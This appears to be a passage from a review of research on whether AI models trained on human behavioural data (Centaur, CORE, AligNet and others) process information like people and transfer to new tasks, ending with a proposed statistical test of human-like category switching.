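Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, asked whether a good fit requires training on human choices. They gave five other language models a description of the two-step task and compared their responses with 300 human decisions. For some models, the difference from Centaur's fit was not statistically significant, but 300 decisions are too few to establish that they fit equally well. The researchers also had to estimate probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times at temperature 0, a setting at which most answers repeat, so the estimates are crude. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a good fit on this task as a sign of human-like processing.

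### Similar scores on familiar experiments, different scores on new ones

In their main experiment, Oh and Gobet measured how well performance on familiar experiments carries over to new ones. They fine-tuned 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. The new experiments were 18 from Psych-201, a larger collection that includes many studies outside Psych-101. They mainly compared eight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, which they trained with the same settings and could give equally long transcripts.

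On new participants in familiar experiments, the eight models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a range of 0.028. On the unseen experiments, they scored between 0.788 and 1.033, a range of 0.244 before rounding. The best model typically gave people's actual choices a probability about 3% higher than the worst model did on familiar experiments, and about 28% higher on unseen ones.

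Fine-tuning was also much less decisive on the new experiments. All 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Nearly all of the other 11 were smaller than that Qwen3 model, so they may have improved with fine-tuning and still not beaten it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, report that Centaur improved on tasks outside its training data by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

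Because people's choices are noisy, models with similar scores on familiar experiments can perform very differently on new ones. Suppose people choose option A 80% of the time on a familiar problem. Even a perfect model would have a negative log-likelihood of 0.500 per choice, where lower is better. A model that predicts 75% scores 0.507, and one that predicts 85% scores 0.509. Now suppose that people choose A only 30% of the time on a new problem, and that the first model predicts 35% while the second predicts 80%. The first scores 0.62 and the second 1.19, a gap that a researcher could not have predicted from their scores on the familiar problem.

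In Oh and Gobet's data, models' scores on familiar experiments gave some information about how they would do on new ones. With the same training settings, larger models within a family tended to do slightly better on familiar experiments and clearly better on new ones. But changing the settings could erase the difference on familiar experiments. One setting controls how many additional numbers fine-tuning can adjust. On familiar experiments, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a high value of this setting scored 0.513, while one with 14 billion parameters and a low value scored 0.516. Oh and Gobet did not report how those two versions did on new experiments, but the larger one may well have done better, because size mattered so much there.

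A measure of process would be especially useful here if it could distinguish between models that fit familiar choices equally well. Oh and Gobet did not test such a measure. Their results imply that model size is a serious rival explanation for any link between process and transfer, because larger models transferred better and might also score differently on a process measure.

### Choosing which experiments to learn from

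More data from the same experiments probably won't solve the problem. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the number of sessions, their largest model's score on familiar experiments improved by less. The first doubling improved it by 0.016 and the fourth by 0.008. They always included all 160 experiments, so they couldn't measure the benefit of adding new kinds of task, but they suspect it would help more than adding sessions.

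In *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026) tested this idea on a small scale. People predicted the next item in a sequence of 50 zeros and ones. The researchers fitted a small network to people's predictions on one kind of sequence, then searched for the kind on which the network would perform worst compared with an ideal learner. They gave that sequence to 100 new people, added their predictions to the data and repeated the process. The first sequence chosen this way was almost perfectly alternating, which a model that only counts how often each item appears cannot predict.

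After the network had been trained on six kinds of sequence, its worst errors were smaller than those of networks trained on randomly chosen kinds. It also matched people's predictions more closely than a rival network on two sequences with new structure, although the rival had been trained on a third more data. But there were only two such sequences, the researchers chose them partly by hand, and all the tasks belonged to one narrow family. Still, the result suggests that a model's agreement with people on new tasks depends on which tasks it was trained on as well as on how many choices.

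### Assistants agree with people less

Many studies that compare language models with people use chat assistants. These start as *base models*, which learn to predict text, and then go through *post-training*, which teaches them to follow instructions or reason correctly. In 2026, Binz and colleagues introduced Psych-201, a dataset of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, and used it to measure how post-training affects models' agreement with humans.

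Post-training almost always made models worse at predicting people. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small, but they have grown. Among instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the drop grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

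Post-trained models also predicted people's exact choices less often than base models did, and the drop was largest in language and reasoning tasks. Post-trained models may be too sure of their answers, given that people's choices vary, but greater certainty alone would not cause this drop because it would leave a model's most likely answer unchanged. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's typical mistakes from text and that training for correct reasoning then removes them.

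This comparison is unusually well controlled because the models in each pair have the same architecture and original training, so neither of these can explain the difference in agreement. The researchers compared only responses, so we can't tell whether post-training changed how the models process a task or only which answers they prefer. Even so, a researcher who finds human-like recall in a base model shouldn't assume that the assistant built from it will agree with people equally well.

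Giving a model details about the person, such as age, nationality and education, didn't help either. It changed the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations.

### CORE: a small model built from theories of memory

Centaur began as a language model and was then trained to imitate people. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, instead built a model, CORE (COntextual Retrieval and Encoding), from psychological principles. It has 452,608 parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur. CORE's forerunners include the context maintenance and retrieval model of free recall.

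CORE reads the transcript of an experiment as a sequence of speech sounds, and each sound becomes a vector x_t. The memory is a matrix H, which links *keys* (cues for finding a memory) to *values* (what the memory contains). At each step the model first works out what its memory already predicts and keeps only the error:

v_t = x_t − H_{t−1} diag(α_t) k_t

It then lets old memories fade and adds the error to what remains:

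H_t = H_{t−1} diag(α_t) + diag(β_t) v_t k_tᵀ

Finally, it uses a query q_t to retrieve whatever has a matching key:

y_t = H_t q_t

The forgetting factors α_t and learning rates β_t lie between 0 and 1. The model calculates them, the key and the query from the current input, so what it stores, forgets and retrieves depends on the context. It has six layers of these memories, each feeding into the next, and the last layer gives a probability for each button the person could press.

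For example, suppose a memory with a single feature holds 0.4, the input is 1, the forgetting factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The memory first fades to 0.36, so the error is 0.64. Adding half of the error brings the memory to 0.68. If the same input arrives again, the memory fades to 0.612, the error is only 0.388, and the memory rises to 0.806. An input changes the memory less when the memory already predicts it well, just as people often learn less from events they expect.

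### What CORE's win over Centaur shows

Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments in 62 studies, using a new set of transcripts based on Psych-201. They then tested it on 597,873 choices from other sessions. CORE's average score per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.55 for a transformer with a matching configuration and 0.65 for Centaur (lower is better). CORE beat the transformer in all 62 studies and Centaur in 47.

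The test sessions came from the same 62 studies as the training sessions. CORE was therefore tested on new people in experiments already used to fit it, which is closer to cross-validation than to Busemeyer and Wang's test. Binz and Schulz do not report a test on studies left out of the fitting entirely.

Many of the studies were new to Centaur. The paper describes no refitting of Centaur on these data, and more than 40 of the 62 studies are listed among those that Psych-201 added to Psych-101. The new transcripts also mark human responses differently from the ones Centaur was trained on, which may have put it at a further disadvantage if it received them in that form. CORE's 47 wins are therefore not evidence that it would predict people better than Centaur in an experiment new to both.

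The comparison with the transformer is fairer, because both models learned from the same studies. The transformer read text as groups of letters instead of speech sounds. But when Binz and Schulz gave CORE groups of letters too, it lost only about a tenth of its advantage, so its design does seem to suit these data.

They also removed CORE's components one at a time. The table shows how much each removal increased the average score per choice, so larger numbers mean a greater loss.

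| Change to CORE | Increase in score per choice | Human effects reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 of 67 |
| One memory layer instead of six | 0.165 | 22 of 67 |
| No forgetting | 0.023 | 42 of 67 |
| Groups of letters instead of speech sounds | 0.012 | not reported |
| Stores inputs instead of errors | 0.007 | not reported |

The one-layer version can't learn how choices lead to outcomes within a session, and it lost most of the effects that depend on such learning. Yet its average score was about 0.60, better than Centaur's 0.65. Beating Centaur in this comparison therefore required very little human-like learning. Storing prediction errors, one of the best-known principles in theories of learning, also made strikingly little difference to the fit.

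### Reproducing the effects of the original studies

The last column of the table comes from a harder test, in which CORE had to act alone, as Namazova and colleagues had asked of Centaur. AI agents wrote a simulation of each experiment and a script to check for the main effects reported in the original paper. Binz and Schulz kept only the effects that the script also found in the human data, which left 67 effects from 32 studies. CORE reproduced 50 of them.

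CORE did best on exploration, where it reproduced 11 of 11 effects, and on learning from rewards, where it reproduced 10 of 11. It did worst on language and social judgment, with 7 of 12. People bring knowledge of words and the world to those tasks, but CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments. It also missed three effects in a study where people learned better by practising one rule at a time than by switching between rules. That failure has more to do with the learning process than with background knowledge.

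An effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the right direction, whatever its size, so some of the 50 may be much stronger or weaker in CORE than in people. Six of the 17 misses were in the right direction but not significant, and some of those effects also disappeared in 15% to 35% of resamples of the human data. The count of 50 is probably a reasonable summary of how CORE behaves in these experiments, but CORE had learned from human choices in the same experiments.

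Binz and Schulz also looked for human-like processes inside CORE. In experiments made up of several separate games, theories of learning predict that people learn less from each outcome as a game goes on, and one theory of memory holds that people start afresh when a new event begins. CORE showed similar patterns. In the part of one layer where each pattern was strongest, learning rates fell during a game in 15 of 17 experiments, and memories faded faster at the start of a new game in all 17. Picking the strongest example exaggerates the match, but the learning trend also appeared in 89 of the layer's 128 dimensions, and the memory trend in 94.

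CORE's process thus resembles human cognition partly by design and partly as a result of fitting, while the processes of its simplified versions resemble human cognition less. Binz and Schulz could fit all of these models to 61 of the 62 studies and test them on the remaining one, repeating this for each study. If the full model kept its advantage over the simplified versions on the held-out studies, that would be direct evidence that its human-like components help it agree with people in new experiments.

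## Training a model to resemble humans and testing what carries over

Binz and Schulz changed how closely CORE resembled people by removing components and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers can also train an existing model to resemble people more. If it then agrees with people more on inputs unlike its training data, its architecture and earlier training can't explain the increase, because neither has changed. A correlation across many different models doesn't rule out those explanations.

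The comparison needs a control, since any extra training changes a model in many ways. Suppose a model agrees with people on 60% of novel images. Agreement rises to 66% in a copy given extra training on human data, and to 64% in a copy given the same amount of extra training without human data. Only 2 of the 6 points come from the human data, and even those may have little to do with process, because human data often include the answers people give. The cleanest experiment would train a model only on how people reach their answers, then test whether its answers match theirs on other inputs. No study appears to have done exactly that, but several come close.

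### Monkey brains and human attention

Early attempts were in vision. Dapello, Kar and colleagues matched a model's representations to those in a late stage of the macaque visual system (*Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, 2023, first released in 2022). They report that the model then behaved more like people and better resisted adversarial attacks. Also in 2022, Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced harmonization, which trains models on human attention. This training gave no consistent gain in Demircan and colleagues' learning tasks.

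Later work suggests that robustness is a poor sign of resemblance. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine networks trained to resist attacks were no more similar to macaque visual cortex than ordinary networks were, although they had become much less similar to the ordinary networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes the corresponding point about behaviour. Dapello and colleagues' result could still hold, because matching a brain might make a network robust even if the reverse is not true.

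### Similar scores, different behaviour

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent completed the set 50 times. For every task, they calculated one overall score and several process measures, such as how often a participant repeated a choice after a win.

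On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. A classifier using only those scores could barely tell people from agents, with an AUROC of 0.55. With the process measures, it reached 0.88. On the other 17 tasks, the AUROC was 0.80 with the scores alone and 0.87 with the process measures.

This is good evidence that equal scores can hide different behaviour, but the comparison favours the process measures. The classifier had one score per task but several process measures. Some of these are accuracy scores for part of a task, such as accuracy at each of five difficulty levels. All the agent runs also came from the same three models, so the classifier could succeed by learning patterns specific to those models.

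People and agents sometimes got different instructions too. In one task, people read that they would lose points for every tile they revealed, but the published prompt for the agents doesn't include this penalty. An agent that doesn't know about the penalty has little reason to stop early. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company whose business is telling people from machines, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

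### Training on process measures

The researchers then tried to make models more human-like on three tasks that can be presented as text. The first was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player repeatedly chooses among four decks of cards with different risks. The second was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The third was information sampling, in which a player reveals numbered tiles before judging which of two rows has the higher numbers.

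They trained two versions of each of five open-weight models, which ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One version learned to imitate people's individual choices. The other also learned to keep its process measures over a whole session close to the human averages. Both versions started from the same model and learned from the same people, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of matching the process measures.

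Rmus and colleagues measured each model's distance from people with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For example, if people repeat their last choice 30% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a model repeats it 40% of the time, d is 10/20 = 0.5. The table gives the average distance across measures, tasks and the five model sizes. Lower values are more human-like.

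| What the test used | Trained to imitate choices | Also trained on process measures |
|---|---|---|
| The trained task and the trained measures | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| The trained task and held-out measures | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| A different task | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Training on process measures nearly halved the models' distance from people on those measures. When the researchers trained models on some of a task's measures and tested them on the ones held out, the average advantage over imitation almost disappeared. The effect was also inconsistent across model sizes. Process training helped the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, made almost no difference at 32 billion, and left the models with 7 and 70 billion further from people than imitation did. On a second distance metric, which compares whole distributions instead of averages, process training did worse than imitation on the held-out measures,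 with an average distance of 0.40 against 0.30.

A model can match people on one measure and differ from them on another. Suppose two players each win half the time. One always repeats its last choice after a win and switches after a loss, while the other flips a coin to decide whether to repeat. Both repeat half the time overall, but after a win the first repeats 100% of the time and the second 50%. Training a model to repeat as often as people do could produce either strategy.

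Process training had no advantage over imitation when models were tested on a different task from the one they were trained on. But both kinds of training may have carried over to some extent. The paper reports the distance from people before training only for the smallest model, where it averaged 0.86. Training on a different task lowered that average to 0.63 with imitation and 0.73 with process measures. Most of the improvement came on the gambling task. On information sampling, process training on another task slightly increased the distance, from 0.89 to 1.00.

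Card sorting was the hardest task to transfer to. After training on a different task, the largest model had a distance of 1.34 if it had learned to imitate people and 1.37 if it had received process training. Centaur is about the same size but learned from human choices in 160 experiments. Its distance was 0.76, although none of those experiments involved card sorting. Broad human data may help more than a precise match on one task. But the two models started from different versions of Llama, and the paper doesn't give either one's distance before training.

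These distances compare the average behaviour of groups. Rmus and colleagues tested whether process resemblance carries over to new tasks, not whether the models gave the same responses as people to the same items. A human-like process can hardly make a model agree with people on a new task if the model doesn't use that process there. The tasks had at most ten trials, so each person's measures are noisy. This noise increases the standard deviation among people, which makes every distance look smaller.

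### AligNet: learning from human similarity judgments

A larger experiment in vision had more encouraging results. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) starts with a weakness in many vision models. They represent close relations well, such as those between breeds of dog, but often miss broader ones, such as a dog and a fish both being animals. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to features such as background colour and texture.

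The human data came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made about photographs of 1,854 objects. The researchers used these judgments to train a model in three steps.

First, they made a *teacher*. They took SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, left its weights unchanged, and fitted a linear transformation to its output. If x is the model's representation of an image, the teacher uses Wx + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are fitted to human choices. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44% to 62%, close to the noise ceiling of 67%. (Guessing gives 33%.)

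The teacher gives a probability to each possible odd one out. If S(i, j) is the similarity of images i and j, the probability that k is the odd one out is

P(k) = exp S(i, j) / [exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k)]

Suppose the similarity is 2 for the fox and the cat, 1 for the fox and the starfish, and 0 for the cat and the starfish. The starfish is then the odd one out with probability 0.67, the cat with 0.24 and the fox with 0.09. The researchers fitted the teacher to estimates of how divided people were over each choice, so its probabilities reflect human uncertainty as well as the most common answer.

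In the second step, the teacher judged 10 million sets of three images from ImageNet, which contains more than a million. Each set had two images from one cluster of similar images and one from another. These judgments make up the AligNet dataset. In the third step, the researchers trained other vision models, the *students*, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for large changes to their original weights.

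### How much the human judgments contributed

The researchers tested the students on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out choices they collected from 473 people. Some image triplets came from three very different categories, some came from a single category, and some had two images from one class and a third from another.

A student might improve only because it learned from a strong teacher. To control for this, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, repeated the procedure with a teacher that had never been fitted to human choices. The table gives the share of Levels choices on which models matched the majority of people, averaged over seven students.

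| Images in each set | Original models | Teacher without human judgments | Teacher with human judgments | One person compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different categories | 44% | 55% | 67% | 62% |
| One category | 52% | 58% | 61% | 66% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 87% | 91% | 94% | 89% |

The human judgments helped most on very different categories, where the original models were weakest. Of the 23-point gain there, about 10 points came with the ordinary teacher and 13 more with the human judgments. On the other two kinds of set, the ordinary teacher produced most of the gain. A model can score above the human figure because it is compared with the majority of five people, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

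In a more demanding test, the researchers compared two versions of the same student, one trained with the human-fitted teacher and one without, and looked for the pairs of photographs on which the two versions disagreed most. For example, one version might represent two pictures of golf carts as alike when the other did not. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the contents of the two photographs were in 200 such pairs. People's ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the first version's similarities and −0.12 with the second's. The instructions told people to ignore superficial features such as style, which probably favoured the first version.

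The Levels judgments were new, but the test was similar to training because it used the same kind of choice that the teacher had learned from, and its photographs came from ImageNet, like those the students had trained on. Other tests used different methods, such as rating pairs of objects or arranging pictures on a screen by similarity. Agreement with people also improved greatly on these tests when the pictures covered many kinds of object. The gains were smaller within single categories, and there was no clear gain for fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that this is because THINGS contains fewer objects of those kinds than animals and vehicles.

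### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the students became more accurate. In one type of test, a classifier learns a category such as "dog" from some breeds, like Dalmatians, and then has to recognise others, like poodles. AligNet training improved accuracy on all four datasets of this kind. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs selected because they fool networks.

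The gains were smaller on unusual-looking images. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points on corrupted images and 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions. But the SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. A newer model, SigLIP2, barely improved on the unusual versions of ImageNet and sometimes did worse.

It is less certain how much of the improvement in accuracy came from human judgments. When the students learned each new category from a single example, most of the gain also appeared with the teacher that had no human data. The human judgments added a small but statistically significant improvement. The evidence for the test with new breeds is less direct. Even the teacher model improved after training on AligNet, which the researchers take as a sign that the human judgments mattered. But that test rewards grouping images by broad category, and so does AligNet training,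 which always contrasts two images from one cluster with a third from another. A network with random weights that learned only from AligNet did almost as well as the pretrained students on two of the four datasets, but far worse when learning ordinary ImageNet categories from one example.

None of these accuracy tests measures agreement with people. The closest thing to a test of agreement on strange images used human judgments of small, distorted patches of photographs. After AligNet training, none of the published scores for five models changed by more than 2 percentage points, and one model became significantly worse on one group of distortions. This test used the models' early layers, which AligNet changes least, so the result doesn't rule out larger effects in later layers.

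### Did the process change?

AligNet changed the students' representations. For instance, images of animals moved closer together and further from images of objects. The original network had placed an image of a lizard near plants of a similar colour or texture, but after the change it was near other animals. The changes were larger in the later layers but also reached the earlier ones.

It is less clear that the students now process images more as people do. The strongest evidence is about time. People take longer over some odd-one-out choices than others, and a student's uncertainty can be compared with how long they take. For sets of very different objects, the correlation was at most 0.18 before training and rose to between about 0.4 and 0.5 afterwards. (The main text and the supplement give slightly different figures.)

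That match could result from the training even if the student and people don't share a procedure. The teacher had learned how divided people were over each choice, and people also took longer over the choices that divided them. A student that reproduces this uncertainty will therefore predict response times to some extent. The student only produces a representation of each picture, and the researchers calculate the odd one out from the similarities between representations. AligNet therefore tests representational similarity. It gives good evidence that training can carry human-like similarity over to new judgments, but little evidence about retrieval or decision-making.

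### Why AligNet transferred better

Rmus and colleagues matched a few averages, such as how often people repeat a choice among four decks. Many different procedures could produce those averages, and matching them gives a model little information about how to sort cards. AligNet instead matched relations among a large number of objects, and those relations are useful in many tasks. For example, knowing that a starfish belongs with a fox and not with a pebble helps with sorting, rating and learning a new category.

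AligNet also started from much broader human data, with millions of choices about 1,854 kinds of object, while each model in the other experiment learned one ten-trial task from about half of the 97 people. But a large number of judgments isn't enough. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained students directly on THINGS, the students almost always became worse than the original models at learning from one example. Lampinen and Greff attribute this to the small number of images, which the models quickly overfit. That probably explains only part of it, because AligNet kept most of its benefit for learning from a few examples with a hundredth as many images. The choice of triplets also mattered, since random triplets gave consistently worse results.

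The tests also differed in how closely they resembled training. The Levels test used the same kind of judgment as training, while Rmus and colleagues' hardest test used another task with its own process measures. In both experiments, transfer weakened as the tests became less like training. For Rmus and colleagues, the benefit of process training shrank on held-out measures and disappeared on a new task. AligNet's gains were large for broad similarity, smaller within categories and close to zero for distorted patches. Likewise, gLocal's training on odd-one-out choices gave no reliable gain in Demircan and colleagues' tasks, where people had to learn a new rule.

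Because all three differences occur together, the two experiments can't show which one matters most. An experiment could separate them by training models on the process measures of one, five or twenty tasks and testing them all on the same new task.

For recall, the results give little reason to expect much from training a model to switch categories as often as people do, because very different lists can have the same switch rate. Training it on which things people consider related, across many categories, seems more promising, but no one appears to have tested this on novel categories.

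Switching could still be a useful predictor even if such training failed. A model that was not trained to switch at the human rate may do so because its memory is organised like a person's. Training directly for the rate can produce it without that organisation, and the rate then no longer indicates a human-like memory.

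## Designing a direct test and avoiding false conclusions

To test whether human-like switching predicts agreement with humans, researchers need to score many models on both. Such a study could easily reach the wrong conclusion, because the model that best fits people's responses isn't always the one whose process is most like theirs.

Researchers can check for this problem with *model recovery*. They generate artificial data from one model, run their usual analysis on all the candidates, and see whether the analysis identifies the model that generated the data. If it often selects a different model, its results on human data deserve little confidence.

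### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Avitan and Golan (*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, 2025) ran this check on 20 vision models, using 4.5 million odd-one-out judgments from THINGS, the collection used to build AligNet. They multiplied each model's representation of every photograph by a matrix fitted so that the resulting similarities best predicted people's choices. They also adjusted how random each model's choices were to match the variation among people. A person's choice matches the most common choice among the others 67.8% of the time.

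Each fitted model then generated artificial choices about new sets of three photographs. The researchers fitted all 20 models from scratch to each model's choices and checked which one best predicted choices about photographs left out of the fitting. By chance, the model that generated the choices would predict best 5% of the time. It did so less than half the time with 100,000 training choices and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million.

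Flexible fitting can erase the differences between models. Suppose two models represent animals by size and habitat, but one gives size three times as much weight as habitat and the other does the reverse. Without fitting, they will often choose different animals as the odd one out. If the researcher can reweight the features, either model can be made identical to the other, and collecting more data won't distinguish them.

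Avitan and Golan's results fit this explanation. The models whose representations changed most during fitting tended to be the hardest to recover. Recovery was also worse for models whose fitted representations varied along more dimensions. Giving every model the same number of features did not improve recovery, so the number of adjustable values was not the problem. The mistakes were systematic, since one version of CLIP was repeatedly chosen as the best match for data that other models had generated.

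The analysis also made errors on broad distinctions, identifying the right kind of training (with labels, without labels, or with captions) only 73.7% of the time in a larger set of 30 models. This weakens claims based on fitted scores that one kind of training makes models more human-like.

With no fitting, the models were easier to tell apart but predicted people much less well. Each increase in the flexibility of the fitting improved prediction but made it harder to identify the right model. With the most flexible fitting, several models came close to the human ceiling and none was significantly better than the rest. A researcher who cared only about predictive accuracy would choose the most flexible fitting, even though it is the worst for identifying the right model.

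The exact percentages apply only to this task and these models. But the simulations were an easier test than human data in one respect, because the candidates always included the true model, which they never do when the data come from people.

Stimuli chosen to make models disagree can make it easier to identify which model generated the data. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) describes a recovery test for judgments of faces in which a held-out copy of each model generates the data, so the analysis has to recognise the type of model and not one particular network. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports that faces chosen this way gave better recovery than random faces in all three sets of stimuli tested. Studies of recall also need data that distinguish the models. Foraging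 and a random walk predict the same pauses, so an analysis of pauses alone would probably fail a recovery test.

### Copies that differ only on new sentences

Even copies of the same model can behave very differently on new inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On familiar kinds of sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

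The researchers then used sentences on which simple shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A copy that predicts that the first sentence implies the second whenever they share the same words will get this wrong. On such sentences, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

Newer systems can show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech recognition model. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. Their error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on familiar speech, but by as much as 8.57 points on another collection of recordings. The run that did best on familiar speech did worst on the other collection.

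The BERT copies differed internally in a way that their scores on familiar inputs did not reveal. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the more successful copies used syntax, while the others treated a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. Later researchers found almost the same two groups by comparing the copies' weights. This gives hope of finding a process measure that predicts behaviour on new inputs.

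One trained copy can't represent a whole type of model. The problem may be worst for unusual categories, which often call for less common words. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models trained from different seeds agreed less reliably about infrequent words than frequent ones. A direct test should therefore measure resemblance and agreement in the same copy, and include several copies of some models to see how much the scores vary by chance.

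### A proposed test

Nobody appears to have run the following test. It is a new proposal that combines methods from existing studies, and its numbers are invented.

The models should vary widely in their retrieval signatures but be about equally capable. A researcher could test the general ability of 100 open-weight models, keep those with similar scores, and choose 40 that cover the widest range of switch ratios. The chosen models should come from as many families as possible. Base models are preferable because post-training usually makes models worse at predicting people.

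Each model would then list members of about ten familiar categories, such as animals and foods, many times. The score should measure how far the model's switch ratio is from people's. If people switch on 50% of transitions, models that switch on 40% and 60% are equally close. Because very different lists can have the same switch ratio, the score should also include differences in cluster length and in the strength of the frequency effect.

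Repeated lists matter because a single list is a noisy measure. If one list has a reliability r of 0.22, the figure suggested by models' lists of uses for a brick and a paperclip, the average of k lists has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine lists would bring it to about 0.72.

For the agreement score, the same models and a new group of people would name ten members of each of 30 unfamiliar categories, such as things that could keep the rain off a camera. Using new people prevents the quirks of one group from affecting both scores. If two people's lists share an average of three answers, and a model's list shares an average of 2.4 with a person's, the model reaches 80% of the human ceiling. The researcher should drop categories on which people hardly agree, using a cutoff set beforehand.

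Researchers should also fix the rest of the analysis in advance. With five signatures, eight temperatures and three ways of measuring overlap, they could calculate 120 correlations, and about six would be significant at the 5% level even if no link existed. They should choose one main correlation and state the smallest value that would matter in practice. They should also compare the signature with agreement on familiar categories as predictors of agreement on unfamiliar ones. If the signature isn't the better predictor, measuring it is unnecessary.

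Model recovery can test this plan too. The researcher would simulate one set of models whose agreement with humans depends on their signatures and another whose agreement depends only on capability, then check whether the analysis can tell the two sets apart.

The last step is to change the signature in one model and measure its agreement with humans again. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* offers a way to make this change. It identifies a direction in the activations of Gemma-2-9B that predicted a switch. Pushing the activations along this direction at one layer raised the switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to 0.07. The control was an equally large push in a random direction.

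Suppose people switch at a rate of 0.50 under the same scoring. If switching like a person causes agreement, agreement should rise as the model's rate moves from 0.29 to 0.50, then fall as the rate approaches 0.70. General damage to the model could not easily explain that pattern, because damage should only lower agreement as the push gets stronger.

The direction came from lists of animals, so the researcher would first have to check that it also changes switching in unfamiliar categories. The method can also have side effects, such as repetition. In a printed sample that stays mostly with farm animals, the model names cow and goat four times each in 21 answers. Such repetition would reduce overlap with people's lists regardless of the switch rate.

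Researchers can instead retrain the model, but this adds chance variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with new seeds and found variation roughly twice the ±3.4 percentage points of sampling error expected on a 1,000-question test. To show an effect, retraining therefore has to change the model's agreement with humans by more than that agreement varies between repeated runs of ordinary training.

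### How many models the test needs

Suppose the test finds a correlation of 0.50 between process resemblance and agreement. Capability has a correlation of 0.60 with resemblance and 0.70 with agreement. The *partial correlation* estimates how strongly resemblance and agreement would be related among models of equal capability:

(0.50 − 0.60 × 0.70) / √[(1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.70²)] = 0.14

Adjusting for capability removes most of the apparent link, and even the remaining 0.14 could be an error, because no test measures capability perfectly. If capability alone connected resemblance and agreement, but the capability test had a reliability of 0.7, the partial correlation would still be about 0.18. It is therefore better to choose models of similar capability than to rely entirely on adjusting for it afterwards. Adjustment can also remove a real effect if processing information as people do helps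 make a model capable.

With few models, the test can reliably detect only strong correlations. At the 5% significance level, it has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.59 with 20 models, or about 0.43 with 40. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.14 with the same probability would take about 400 models.

Noisy scores make this harder. If the resemblance score has a reliability of 0.7 and the agreement score 0.6, a true correlation of 0.60 shrinks on average to

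0.60 × √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

Twenty models would have been just enough to detect the original correlation of 0.60, but a test with 20 models would detect a correlation of 0.39 only about 40% of the time. Detecting the smaller correlation as reliably would take about 50 models. Collecting more lists and more human answers may be easier than finding 30 more suitable models.

These calculations assume that the models are independent, which models from one family are not. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shows how much this can matter. Nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent votes they were worth is

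9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Kohli's figure is for votes on individual questions, but a similar formula applies to a correlation across models. Suppose 20 models come from five families of four, and models in the same family have a correlation of 0.7 on both resemblance and agreement. The 20 models are then equivalent to roughly 20/(1 + 3 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about eight, independent ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the correlation between resemblance and agreement, its true value would have to be about 0.85, compared with 0.59 if all 20 models were independent.

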